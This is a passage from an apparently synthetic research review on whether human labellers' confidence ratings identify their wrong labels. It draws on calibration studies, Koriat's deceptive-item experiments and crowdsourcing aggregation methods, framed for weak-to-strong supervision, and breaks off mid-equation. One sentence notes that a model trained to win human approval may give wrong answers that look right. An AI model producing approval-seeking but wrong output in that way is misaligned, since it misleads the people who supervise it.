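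For someone using people's ratings, the cause matters mainly because it affects the remedy. Unlike a uniform upward shift, random error changes the ranking of a person's labels. Juslin and colleagues estimated an error variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If all of this were random error in individual ratings, a person whose real confidence in two answers was 70% and 80% would rate them in the wrong order about 31% of the time. Averaging several ratings of each answer would make such mistakes less frequent if the errors were independent.

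The psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence, which need not occur together: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly believing that one did better than others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but underrate themselves relative to others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but overrate themselves relative to others. Labellers given a hard batch could therefore make opposite errors when asked how likely they are to be right and how they compare with other labellers. Excessive certainty shows up most clearly when people estimate quantities. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, but 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside. A confidence rating for a single two-option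 answer mixes overestimation with excessive certainty.

### What training and feedback change

Feedback can correct the average level of confidence quickly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. The participants improved considerably, with almost all of the gain coming after the first round of feedback. A three-session version gave a similar result. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

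The training did not make people more sensitive to difficulty. Fifteen of the trainees later took the 500-question test, along with eight experts. The experts were researchers and assistants familiar with the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Accuracy at which confidence would be right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 0.37 | 78% |
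| Trained | 67% | 0.30 | 63% |
| Experts | 75% | 0.60 | 58% |

The trained group was the best calibrated of the three, but the test was about as hard as the questions they had trained on. On a much easier or harder test, they would probably have lost much of this advantage. The experts adjusted their confidence to difficulty better than the other groups, though imperfectly, and all eight were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the experts knew about the overconfidence bias and had overcorrected for it.

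Training also changed how often people claimed to be certain. Untrained participants gave 100% confidence to 22.4% of their answers, and 85% of those were right. Trained participants gave it to 9.6%, and 96% of those were right. A filter that keeps only "certain" labels would be much more accurate after training, but it would keep fewer than half as many. The higher accuracy doesn't show that trained participants were better at ranking their answers by how likely they were to be right, because a stricter threshold usually raises accuracy even when the ranking stays the same. If a project pooled equal numbers of labels from both groups and kept the "certain" ones, 70% would come from the untrained participants.

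In an experiment described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, two kinds of training made students less overconfident, but only one improved their labels. In 1962 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked students to decide from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. He then taught some of the students four simple diagnostic rules, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. Other students received feedback on their calibration instead, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74% with no change in accuracy.

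Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated people. The United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. For the period immediately after the forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies of rain by an average of 3 percentage points. For the most distant period, the difference was still only 5 points, partly because forecasters used high probabilities less often when looking further ahead. People in laboratory experiments mostly fail to adjust to difficulty in this way. The forecasters had years of practice with probabilities, repeatedly made the same kind of judgement, and soon learned whether it had rained.

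Earlier forecasters did worse. In a 1951 study, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, because the public resents unexpected rain more than a forecast of rain that never comes. Annotators might likewise skew their ratings if a project penalises one kind of mistake more than another.

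Unlike forecasters, labellers on tasks too hard to check cannot learn whether they were right. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that an ideally rational person who learns the outcome of every earlier event before judging the next should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, that person should expect this only under restrictive conditions, which include regarding the events as independent. Questions that share a misleading cue are not independent, because a person who is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the others.

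### Level and ranking on hard questions

The hard-easy effect distorts the level of confidence, so it mainly harms filters with a fixed threshold, especially one set using easier questions. Suppose a project tests the untrained labellers on questions with known answers, finds that they are 78% confident and 78% accurate, and takes their confidence ratings at face value from then on. On a harder batch, where they get 60% right, their average confidence would be about 71%, and the project would overestimate the labels' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Projects that lack answers to the hard questions can easily make this mistake, because the questions they can check tend to be easier.

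The ranking probably gets worse on hard questions too. When every question in a set is equally difficult, the model of normally distributed margins described earlier gives these values, even for a person whose confidence perfectly reflects the evidence:

| Accuracy | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.58 |

This decline can occur without bias or poor self-knowledge. Training labellers to report their confidence more honestly wouldn't remove it, but teaching them more about the task might.

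The laboratory results for very hard tasks mostly fit this pattern. Lichtenstein and colleagues report two tasks on which people performed at about chance level. People got 53% right when judging whether European or Asian children had made certain drawings, and 47% when predicting from charts whether stocks would rise or fall. Confidence had no visible relation to accuracy on either task, so a filter based on confidence could not have separated right answers from wrong ones. On a third task, telling European handwriting from American, people who had studied ten correctly labelled samples got 71% right, while those who had studied unlabelled samples got 51% right. The first group was also much better calibrated.

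Confidence can weakly predict accuracy even when people think they are guessing. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) describes an experiment in which people matched pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know with their English equivalents. They were right 53.6% of the time when they called their answer a wild guess and 65.9% of the time when they thought it reasonably likely to be right. Even the confident answers would make poor labels. Koriat later found that the relationship between confidence and accuracy reverses on questions that most people get wrong.

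Some kinds of difficulty make people more confident in their wrong answers. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026), a review of visual experiments, describes one in which people looked for a tilted pattern among up to 15 upright ones and said which way it leaned. Adding more upright patterns lowered accuracy and raised confidence in the wrong answers. This is probably because each pattern looks slightly more or less tilted than it is, so adding patterns raises the chance that one will look strongly tilted the wrong way. Such errors would move up the ranking as the task got harder. Rahnev stresses that accuracy and confidence usually rise and fall together, and that exceptions are rare and often moderate in size.

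Choosing more knowledgeable labellers may not solve the ranking problem. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compares experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. But their resolution was as low as the nonexperts', and they were at least as confident in their wrong answers.

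## Laboratory experiments on questions that mislead most people

People are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. But most people choose the right answer on most questions, so their confidence could be related to either correctness or popularity. To tell which, an experimenter needs questions that most people get wrong.

### Right answers and popular answers

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, collected misleading questions from earlier studies and mixed them with ordinary ones to make a test of 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. Forty-one psychology students at the University of Haifa answered every question and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. After a short break, they took the whole test again.

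Koriat then sorted the questions by how the students had answered them the first time. He counted a majority as real if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer, which would rarely happen by chance.

| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 35 | 81% | 78% | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 53% | 65% | 0.04 |
| Most students wrong | 13 | 23% | 69% | −0.24 |

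Gamma measures how well a person's confidence ranks their right answers above their wrong ones. It pairs each right answer with each wrong one and leaves out pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the share of the remaining pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong answer does. If there were no ties, a gamma of 0.47 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.74, and −0.24 to 0.38.

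On the 13 deceptive questions, students tended to be more confident when they were wrong. This was true of 29 of the 39 students who had both right and wrong answers to compare. The reversal was weaker than the normal relationship. Students were 4.8 points more confident in wrong answers than in right ones on the deceptive questions, but 15.8 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones on ordinary questions with equally large majorities. The pattern was much the same in the better-informed half of the students as in the rest.

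Trivia questions might be a special case, so Koriat, in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (2011), repeated the test with pictures. Thirty-nine students looked at 40 pairs of irregular lines and judged which line in each pair was longer. Gamma was 0.32 on the 32 pairs that most students got right and −0.25 on the 8 that most got wrong. Another 41 students compared the areas of two shapes, and most of them were wrong on 15 of the 40 pairs. The same reversal appeared, even though the screen showed everything the students needed to answer correctly.

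*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together results from 16 experiments, 11 of them from Koriat's own laboratory. The tasks included guessing the meanings of foreign words, comparing the positions of cities, recognising sentences and predicting other people's preferences. In all 16, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on ordinary items, and the reverse was true on misleading items.

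In the same paper, Koriat reports a new experiment with 120 students. He took items from five of the earlier tasks and balanced them, so that the final analysis had 62 items that most people got right and 62 that most got wrong. When he plotted average confidence against the share of people who got each item right, the points formed a U. Confidence was high on items that almost everyone got right, about as high on items that almost everyone got wrong, and lowest on items that split people evenly. Average confidence was nearly identical on the two halves of the set, 70.0% and 69.8%, although accuracy was 69% on the items most people got right and 31% on the rest.

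AUROC was 0.60 on the ordinary items, 0.43 on the deceptive ones and 0.52 on both together, so confidence barely predicted correctness across the whole set. Koriat then rescored every item, counting the majority's answer as correct even when it was wrong, and AUROC on the whole set rose to 0.59.

These figures give a rough estimate of how a confidence filter would affect human labels. Suppose that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, and that the filter keeps the more confident half of each person's labels. Purity would then rise from 69% to 75% on the ordinary items and fall from 31% to 27% on the deceptive ones. In a batch with 10% deceptive items, overall purity would rise from 65% to 70%, and the deceptive items' share of the errors would rise from 20% to 24%, making the remaining errors slightly more systematic. This shift is much smaller than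 in the theory section's hypothetical batch, which assumed a sharper reversal than Koriat measured and a filter that worked much better on ordinary items.

### The self-consistency model

Koriat explains these results with a model of how people reach an answer and judge their confidence in it. The model applies, for example, to the earlier question of whether Rome or New York is further north.

1. Every question has a pool of considerations that could come to mind, such as facts, images, associations and hunches. New York's cold winters are in this pool, and so is Rome's position on a map of Europe. People with similar experience share roughly the same pool.
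2. Each person draws a small random sample from the pool. Koriat's calculations mostly assume about seven considerations.
3. Each consideration counts as one vote, and the person chooses the answer with more votes.
4. Confidence depends on how one-sided the vote was. The person doesn't go back over the considerations, but relies on how much conflict they felt and how long they took to decide.

Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favour New York. If each person samples seven, 87% of people will get a majority for New York and choose it. About 33% of samples will contain six or seven considerations for New York, but only 0.4% will contain six or seven for Rome. People who answer "New York" will have an average of 5.2 considerations supporting their answer, compared with 4.3 for people who answer "Rome". The people who give the popular answer will therefore be more confident in it.

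This calculation does not depend on where the two cities are. If the question had been which city has colder winters, the same votes would have produced the same confidence in a right answer. Confidence is in effect an estimate of how likely a person is to give the same answer again after drawing a new sample of considerations. It correlates with correctness on most questions because most of what people remember supports the right answer.

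Students in the line-length experiment judged every pair of lines five times, so Koriat could test two predictions of the model. First, people who change their minds between rounds should be less confident when they give their less frequent answer. Koriat found that confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 62.7 for the more frequent answer and 59.0 for the other. Second, if people draw on a shared pool, the answers that one person keeps giving should be popular with others. When a student repeated a first-round answer in at least two of the four later rounds, 75% of the other students had given the same answer in the first round, compared with 43% when the student repeated it once or never.

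A team that distrusts confidence ratings might ask its labellers each question twice and keep only the answers that match, but the model implies that this filter has the same weakness. In the general-knowledge experiment, Koriat found that on the second test students repeated 86% of majority answers and 77% of minority answers. On the deceptive questions, they were more likely to repeat a wrong answer than a right one. They also answered these questions faster when they were wrong, so response time wouldn't help either.

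The model overstates the reversal. For a question on which 69% of people choose the majority answer, the model with samples of seven predicts an AUROC of 0.63 if the majority is right and 0.37 if it is wrong. The balanced experiment, where majorities averaged about this size, gave 0.60 and 0.43, so the first prediction is close but the second is too low. One likely reason is that some people who answer a deceptive question correctly know the answer. The 2008 test asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and one participant told Koriat afterwards that he had got it right because he had lived in Canberra for most of his life. Labellers like him are right and have good reason to be certain, but the model does not account for them. The reversal should be weaker in projects that can recruit more of them.

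### Deceptive sentences and related words

In most of his experiments, Koriat decided which items were deceptive after seeing the answers. Other psychologists chose deceptive items in advance, based on a theory of why people would answer them incorrectly.

Brewer and Sampaio had people study a list of sentences and later say whether each test sentence had been on it. In their 2006 experiment, the deceptive sentences made it easy to confuse a word with its synonym, so people who remembered only the gist would answer wrongly. Koriat reports that people were right on 71% of the ordinary sentences and 31% of the deceptive ones. On a seven-point scale, their confidence in ordinary sentences averaged 5.4 when they were right and 4.8 when they were wrong. For deceptive sentences, it averaged 5.0 when right and 5.8 when wrong. Gamma for the deceptive sentences was −0.44, a stronger reversal than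 in Koriat's own general-knowledge test.

In a later experiment, they used sentences that people complete from general knowledge. Participants read that a hungry python caught a mouse, and many then wrongly recognised a sentence in which it ate the mouse. Geography questions gave the same result. Many people wrongly believe that Lima is west of Miami because they picture South America as lying directly below North America. Brewer and Sampaio think that people judge a memory by how familiar, vivid or complete it feels. These are usually good signs of accuracy, but people cannot tell when they are not.

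In two experiments by Roediger and DeSoto, participants studied lists of words and then took a recognition test that included new words closely related to the studied ones. They were more confident when they wrongly accepted a related new word than when they correctly rejected one. Koriat found a similar result when he reanalysed data from Kurdi and colleagues. For studied words, average confidence was higher on right answers (72) than on wrong ones (54), but for closely related new words it was lower on right answers (58) than on wrong ones (65).

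The word lists fit Koriat's account less well than the sentences do. Roediger and DeSoto's participants answered 56% to 57% of the related words correctly, so these words did not mislead most people. If confidence followed the popular answer, it should have been higher when participants correctly rejected a related word than when they wrongly accepted one. Roediger and DeSoto propose instead that the more a new word overlaps with what people have stored in memory, the more likely they are to accept it and the surer they are.

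A simpler possibility is that people are generally surer when they say "old" than when they say "new". Since "old" is always right for a studied word and always wrong for a related new word, this bias would make people more confident when they are right about studied words and when they are wrong about related new ones. Labellers who look for faults in a text or a program may have a similar bias, such as feeling surer after finding a fault than after finding none. Selecting the most confident labels separately within each class, as Burns and colleagues did, would at least stop such a bias from favouring one class over the other.

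### Warnings, bets and second opinions

If people could recognise deceptive items, a project could ask its labellers to flag them. *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items* (Koriat, 2017) reports five small experiments that tested whether people can. Koriat warned participants that there were some items most people get wrong, and asked them to say which.

| Items and information given | Ordinary items called deceptive | Deceptive items called deceptive |
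|---|---|---|
| Lines and shapes, with a warning that some are deceptive | 51% | 53% |
| Lines and shapes, with a warning that exactly half are | 49% | 51% |
| Geography questions, with a warning | 47% | 46% |
| Geography questions, with a warning and the right answers | 42% | 61% |
| Trick problems and ordinary calculations | 20% | 45% |

In the first three experiments, people could not tell the two kinds of item apart. The groups had between 18 and 50 members, so a slight ability could have gone unnoticed, but it would not have been much use for flagging. The participants knew which answers were popular but couldn't tell when the popular answer was wrong. Before the first warning, they guessed which line or shape most people would choose, and on deceptive pairs they named the incorrect one as the popular choice 81% of the time.

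Other participants could identify many of the misleading geography questions once they had seen the right answers. Koriat suggests that quiz writers can find so many misleading questions for the same reason. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can see why Sydney is tempting. People who are collecting labels because they lack the answers can't spot misleading questions this way.

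Trick problems were easier to recognise. One described a frog at the bottom of a 30-metre well that climbs two metres each day and slides back one metre each night. It reaches the top on day 29, but the quick answer is 30 days. People called such problems deceptive more than twice as often as ordinary calculations. They were also less confident in their solutions, averaging 77% against 90%, so a confidence filter would remove more of the trick problems than of the ordinary ones. Koriat thinks that people can sense a trap when the wrong answer comes from a quick intuition and the right one from careful thought, but not when the same kind of thinking produces both. He calls this comparison only suggestive, because the two sets of problems may have differed in other ways.

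Having money at stake doesn't seem to help people either. Koriat reports that in one of his earlier experiments, participants bet on their own answers. On ordinary items they bet more on their right answers and made money, but on deceptive items they bet heavily on their wrong answers and lost money.

Some projects have two people label each item and, when they disagree, follow the more confident one. Koriat, in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), tested this rule with 40 pairs of students who judged line lengths and another 40 pairs who answered true-or-false geography questions. The rule made labels more accurate on ordinary items and less accurate on deceptive ones. On deceptive items, the average student was right 33.8% of the time and the rule was right 30.8% of the time, while following the less confident member would have given about 37%. Over all the items, which included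 an unusually large share of deceptive ones, accuracy was almost the same whether one followed the more confident member (61.8%) or the less confident one (60.2%).

The students also discussed each item and agreed on a joint answer. One might expect this to expose mistakes, since each member could raise objections that the other had missed. On the geography questions, accuracy changed as follows:

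| Stage | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before discussion | 79% | 34% |
| Joint answer | 89% | 21% |
| Alone, after discussion | 83% | 26% |

Discussion had a larger effect than the confidence rule, in the same direction. It also raised confidence on both kinds of question. After talking to a partner, students were less accurate on the deceptive questions, but their average confidence on them rose from 80% to 85%. Koriat suggests that the two partners draw different considerations from the same pool. If most of the pool supports the wrong answer, sharing what they remember gives them more reasons to choose it. Discussion may have a different effect when one person can prove the answer to another. In logic problems, for example, other researchers have found that a group often adopts the right answer even if the person proposing it is less confident than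 the others.

### How common deceptive items are

How well a confidence filter works depends on how many deceptive items a batch contains. Koriat had to search the literature and run several pretests to find enough of them for his 2008 test, and half the items in the balanced experiment were deceptive by design. That experiment's overall AUROC of 0.52 therefore doesn't predict how well a filter would work in an ordinary labelling project.

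Questions drawn at random give a better idea of how well human confidence filters out wrong labels, and on these it is useful. Koriat reports an earlier experiment in which he picked pairs of European countries at random and asked people to compare them. People were right about 79% of the time, and the AUROC of their confidence was 0.67. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, keeping the more confident half of these labels would raise purity from 79% to 87%.

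Three of the 16 experiments give a rough estimate of how common misleading items are, because Koriat had made no attempt to include such items in them. People predicted which of two options most others would choose in questions about personal preferences, social beliefs and social attitudes. Most people were wrong on 10 of 60 items in the first experiment, 4 of 60 in the second and 4 of 50 in the third, or 11% overall. Some of these were probably hard items on which accuracy fell just below 50% by chance. Predicting other people's opinions is also an unusual task, so the figure may not apply to factual questions.

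There is no comparable count for tasks beyond human competence, so any claim about them is an inference. Koriat thinks that deceptive items are rare in everyday life because evolution and learning have fitted people's judgement to their surroundings, and people keep using cues that have usually worked. This reasoning is less reassuring when labellers judge things they have never been able to check, such as a long proof or a large program. Cues from easier cases, like a fluent explanation or a familiar method, may no longer indicate that an answer is right. If the answers come from a model trained to win human approval, some wrong answers may look right because training rewarded answers that looked right.

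Lower accuracy by itself also suggests more deceptive items. Suppose the share of people who get each item right is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If average accuracy is 78%, about 8% of the items will fall below 50%. If it is 60%, about 31% will. Professionals can also face deceptive items. Nearly all the physicians in the earlier study got the harder cases wrong, although they may not all have made the same mistake.

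On the other hand, people may be guessing on tasks that are far beyond them. Those tasks would be hard rather than deceptive, like the 57 questions without a clear majority in the 2008 test. People were less confident on those questions than on the others, so a confidence filter would tend to remove them from a mixed batch.

The people running a project could partly tell from their labellers' confidence ratings which of these situations they were in. If the labellers were guessing, their average confidence should be low. But high average confidence would be ambiguous, because people in the balanced experiment were just as confident on the items that misled them as on the items they mostly got right.

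## Data from annotation work: do annotators' confidence ratings flag their wrong labels?

Laboratory experiments use questions with known answers, and most participants try to answer them properly. But in paid annotation, many annotators work online and unsupervised, some of them carelessly, and the labels that researchers check their work against can also be wrong.

### Matching database columns

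Two databases may store the same information under different column names, so anyone who merges them has to work out which columns match. Solomon, Genossar and colleagues (2023), in *LOUC*, collected judgements on this task from 147 people, who were either paid workers from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific or students at the Technion in Israel. Each person judged the same 30 pairs of columns, half of them real matches, for a total of 4,410 decisions.

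Participants rated each pair from 0 (certainly not a match) to 100 (certainly a match). The researchers converted the distance from 50 into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{confidence} = 2 \times \left|\frac{\text{rating}}{100} - 0.5\right|$$

The average score was 0.51. When the researchers compared these scores with accuracy, participants tended to look underconfident, but the scale may explain this. A rating of 75 most naturally means a 75% chance that the columns match. Someone who is right about 75% of such pairs is calibrated, but their score is 0.50, so they look underconfident by 25 points. The average score of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of about 75%. If participants meant their ratings as probabilities, they were underconfident on average only if they got more than about 75% of the pairs right.

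Solomon and colleagues compared confidence on true matches with confidence on true non-matches and found similar distributions. For filtering, a comparison of right and wrong labels would be more useful, but this one is still informative because accuracy differed greatly between the two groups. Participants called 2,781 pairs a match when only 2,205 were, so their accuracy was 26 percentage points higher on true matches than on non-matches. Because confidence was similar, a confidence filter would keep about the same share of labels from both groups, even though far more of the labels on non-matches were wrong. The filter might still remove errors within each group, but the paper does not compare confidence on right and wrong labels within a group.

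Leave-one-out calibration, the measure that gives the paper its name, shows how much a single decision adds to a person's miscalibration. It compares the gap between confidence and accuracy over all of the person's decisions with the gap when that decision is left out. The measure clearly separates right decisions from wrong ones, but largely because of how it is calculated. For an underconfident person, a right answer raises accuracy and so usually widens the gap, while a wrong answer narrows it. The calculation requires the true answer, so it cannot flag wrong labels in a project that has no answer key.

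### Careless work and doubtful reference labels

Solomon and colleagues removed participants who performed poorly before analysing the data. A project can attract many such people. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether a text was factually consistent with its source. Three workers labelled each of 400 texts, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their choice. Only workers with an approval rate of at least 97% on earlier tasks could take part. Even so, the researchers rejected 1,163 submissions and accepted 1,200.

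The accepted labels were also poor. Two workers who judged the same text agreed 60.5% of the time, which is little better than chance given how often they chose each label. The majority vote was "consistent" for 76% of the texts, but the original label was "consistent" for only 11% to 53%, depending on the dataset. Of the texts that all three workers labeled consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original label and a corrected one.

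The paper does not report whether confidence was higher on right labels than on wrong ones. Even if it was, filtering by confidence could have improved labels like these only to a limited extent. In Koriat's comparisons of randomly chosen European countries, keeping the more confident half was estimated to multiply the odds that a label was right by about 1.8. If 55% of the crowdworkers' labels were right and their confidence was equally informative, the same filter would raise that share to 69%.

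Confidence ratings can't distinguish a careless worker who picks a label at random from an honest one who has no idea. If both choose a low rating, this does no harm, because their labels are about equally likely to be wrong and a filter removes both. But if a careless worker always chooses the top rating, all of their wrong labels become confident errors. Nahum and colleagues detected careless work by reading the explanations. They rejected submissions that lacked a meaningful explanation, repeated the same text across items, copied the text they were supposed to judge, or gave reasons that contradicted the label. A reviewer can check most of these faults without knowing the right answer, so this screening could still work on tasks that are too hard for the reviewer. Workers who labelled more texts also tended to be more accurate, either because they learned from practice or because careful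 workers stayed longer.

The original labels came from more careful annotation, but they also contained errors. Two of the researchers relabelled every text on which a group of language models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The task was hard for them too, and they agreed on only 76% of these texts at first and 93% after discussion. Most of the changes they made in discussion were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", where one had found a fault that the other had missed. The researchers would not have caught errors that the models shared with the original annotators.

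Wrong reference labels distort any measurement of how well confidence flags errors, because some of an annotator's confident right labels count as errors and some of their hesitant wrong ones count as right. Suppose an annotator is right 75% of the time and their confidence has a true AUROC of 0.75. If 13% of the reference labels (the average error rate across the four datasets) are wrong at random, the measured AUROC will be only about 0.66.

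Reference errors that annotators share have the opposite effect. If a misleading cue fooled the people who made the reference labels, an annotator who confidently makes the same mistake is marked right. In Koriat's balanced experiment, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.59 when he counted the majority's answer as correct. Two of the four datasets that Nahum and colleagues examined took their original labels from a majority vote of three annotators. In such data, confidence that merely follows popular opinion can look like a good guide to correctness.

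### Weighting votes by confidence

When a project collects several labels for each item, it can use annotators' confidence ratings to decide how much each label should count. *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) does this by extending a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979.

The Dawid–Skene method works without an answer key. It first estimates the true labels from the workers' votes, then estimates each worker's error rates by comparing their labels with those estimates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to workers with lower estimated error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Oyama and colleagues also estimate how often each worker reports high confidence when right and when wrong.

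The earlier formula for purity shows how this changes the weight of a vote. Here $a$ is a worker's accuracy, and $h$ and $f$ are the shares of their right and wrong labels that they give with high confidence. If these figures are the same for both possible answers, one vote multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{h}{f} \;\text{ (high confidence)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{1-h}{1-f} \;\text{ (low confidence)}$$

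If a worker is right 70% of the time, and is confident in 60% of their right labels and 30% of their wrong ones, each confident vote contributes a factor of 4.7 and each hesitant vote a factor of 1.3. If the worker is confident equally often when right and when wrong, confidence makes no difference. If they are confident more often when wrong than when right, the method gives their confident votes less weight than their hesitant ones.

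Oyama and colleagues tested two versions, one that estimates the confidence figures separately for each worker and one that uses the same figures for everyone. In the first test, 100 Mechanical Turk workers chose between two names for the bird in each of ten photographs and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers divided the workers into groups of various sizes and combined the labels within each group. With groups of five or ten, both versions were more accurate than a simple majority vote and the original Dawid–Skene method. The version with separate figures for each worker was by far the most accurate with groups of five. With groups of 50, all four methods were about equally accurate.

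The second test used 120 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing service. With ten answers per question, a majority vote was as accurate as the confidence methods. With an average of five, the confidence methods were more accurate, but this time the version that used the same figures for all workers was the most accurate. Oyama and colleagues suggest this was because workers' average confidence varied less than in the bird test, so there was less to gain from treating them separately.

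These results suggest that confidence ratings can partly make up for having few labels per item. They are weaker evidence about which version to use, because every group in the first test labelled the same ten photographs, and with five workers the individual version had to estimate 30 worker-specific figures from 50 labels and 50 ratings.

The bird test also showed that workers with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.46), although many were clearly overconfident or underconfident. This correlation across workers could arise even if no worker's confidence distinguished their right labels from their wrong ones, so it is weak evidence of how well a filter would work on one person's labels.

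### When the majority is wrong

Methods like these estimate how reliable each worker is from how often workers agree with each other. Baba warns in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* that most of them often fail when the majority is wrong, as can happen on questions that require specialist knowledge. Adding confidence ratings does not remove this weakness, because the method also estimates $h$ and $f$ from agreement. On a deceptive question, the workers who confidently give the popular wrong answer look reliable and well informed. Koriat's participant who knew the capital of Australia because he had lived there would look overconfident, and the method would give his confidence less weight on other questions.

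One remedy Baba describes is to vote on sets of questions instead of single ones. Suppose two of ten workers know the answers to three yes-or-no questions and the other eight guess. There are eight possible combinations of answers, so on average one guesser will choose each. The right combination gets about three votes and each wrong one gets about one, which makes the two experts easy to find. This works because guessers rarely agree on a whole set of answers. If the same cues mislead all eight, they will agree on the same wrong combination and outvote the experts.

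Instead of collecting confidence ratings, a project can measure confidence by how much annotators agree. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 39 sets of human labels. On average, the share of annotators who voted for the winning answer understated how often that answer was correct, while the Dawid–Skene method was overconfident.

Vote shares are too low because they don't account for how strongly independent votes support the winning answer. If ten independent annotators are each right 70% of the time on a question with two equally likely answers, an answer that wins by seven votes to three is right about 97% of the time, although its vote share is 70%. The Dawid–Skene method accounts for this, but it assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. When several make the same mistake for the same reason, their votes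 are weaker evidence than the method assumes, which is probably one cause of its overconfidence.

Singer and colleagues also found that averaging the two kinds of confidence, then rescaling the result on items with known answers, reduced the average calibration error of majority voting from 12.0% to 8.5%. Like other rescaling, this does little to improve the ranking, because a nine-to-one vote normally still ranks above a seven-to-three vote, even when the nine people were all misled in the same way.

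### Rescaling each annotator's ratings

A filter that applies one threshold to everyone keeps more labels from annotators who give high ratings, as in the earlier example of two labellers who differed only in overconfidence. Oyama and colleagues avoided this by splitting each worker's ratings at their median, so about half of each worker's labels counted as confident. Other options are to rank each person's labels separately or to adjust their ratings using questions with known answers.

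Rescaling helps most when annotators are about equally accurate. When they are not, it also removes any useful information in their average confidence. Suppose two annotators each label 100 items. The stronger one is right on 95% of the half they are more confident about and 85% of the rest, while the weaker one is right on 65% and 55%. A filter keeps half of the 200 labels.

| Ratings used by the filter | Labels kept | Purity |
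|---|---|---|
| Raw, with the stronger annotator always more confident | All of the stronger annotator's | 90% |
| Raw, with the weaker annotator always more confident | All of the weaker annotator's | 60% |
| Rescaled for each annotator | The more confident half of each annotator's | 80% |

Without a filter, 75% of the labels would be right. If the weaker annotator overrates themselves, filtering on raw ratings is much worse than not filtering. This is a realistic risk because crowdworkers often misjudge their own competence and take on tasks beyond it. Rescaling the ratings gives the same 80% whichever annotator is more confident. A project can do better by testing both annotators on questions with known answers and keeping the stronger one's labels. But if the real task is too hard to check, the test has to use easier questions, and the annotator who does better on those may not be better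 at the real task.

Rescaling also gives careless workers too much influence. Suppose half the labels come from people who choose both labels and ratings at random, and the other half from honest annotators who are right 80% of the time overall and 90% of the time on their more confident half. Then 65% of all the labels are right. Keeping the more confident half of each person's labels raises this to only 70%, because half of the random labels remain. Removing the careless workers instead raises it to 80%, and then filtering by confidence raises it to 90%. A project with as many poor submissions as Nahum and colleagues received would therefore benefit from screening its workers first.

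Some ratings contain too little information to rescale. Oyama and colleagues mention a test in which people stated the probability that an answer was right, and more than 60% of their responses were 0% or 100%. If an annotator gives the top rating to seven labels out of ten, a median split has to put two of those seven in the low-confidence group arbitrarily. A median split also assumes that annotators received similar work. Someone with an easy batch may be right about nearly everything, but half of their labels will still count as doubtful.

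Rescaling that preserves the order of a person's ratings also leaves confident errors on deceptive items ranked as high as before. The method of Oyama and colleagues is more flexible, since it can learn that a particular worker's confidence signals error. But in Koriat's experiments, the same people's higher confidence went with correct answers on ordinary items and wrong answers on deceptive ones. A single pair of values for $h$ and $f$ averages over both kinds of item. If most items are ordinary, the method will learn that the worker's confidence signals a correct label, and it will give extra weight to their confident votes on the deceptive items too.

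## Measurements on small models: do their probabilities flag their wrong labels?

Before the small model in a weak-to-strong experiment labels anything, researchers fine-tune it on true labels for the same task. This gives it feedback on its errors thousands of times, whereas human annotators rarely learn which of their labels were wrong. The usual training method also pushes the model's probabilities towards its real accuracy.

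### Why fine-tuning on true labels calibrates a model

Fine-tuning normally minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each training item, the loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the true label. Suppose the model cannot tell 100 training items apart, and the true label is "yes" for 60 of them. Its average loss depends on the probability it gives to "yes":

$$\text{at } 0.7:\quad 0.6\times(-\ln 0.7) + 0.4\times(-\ln 0.3) = 0.696$$

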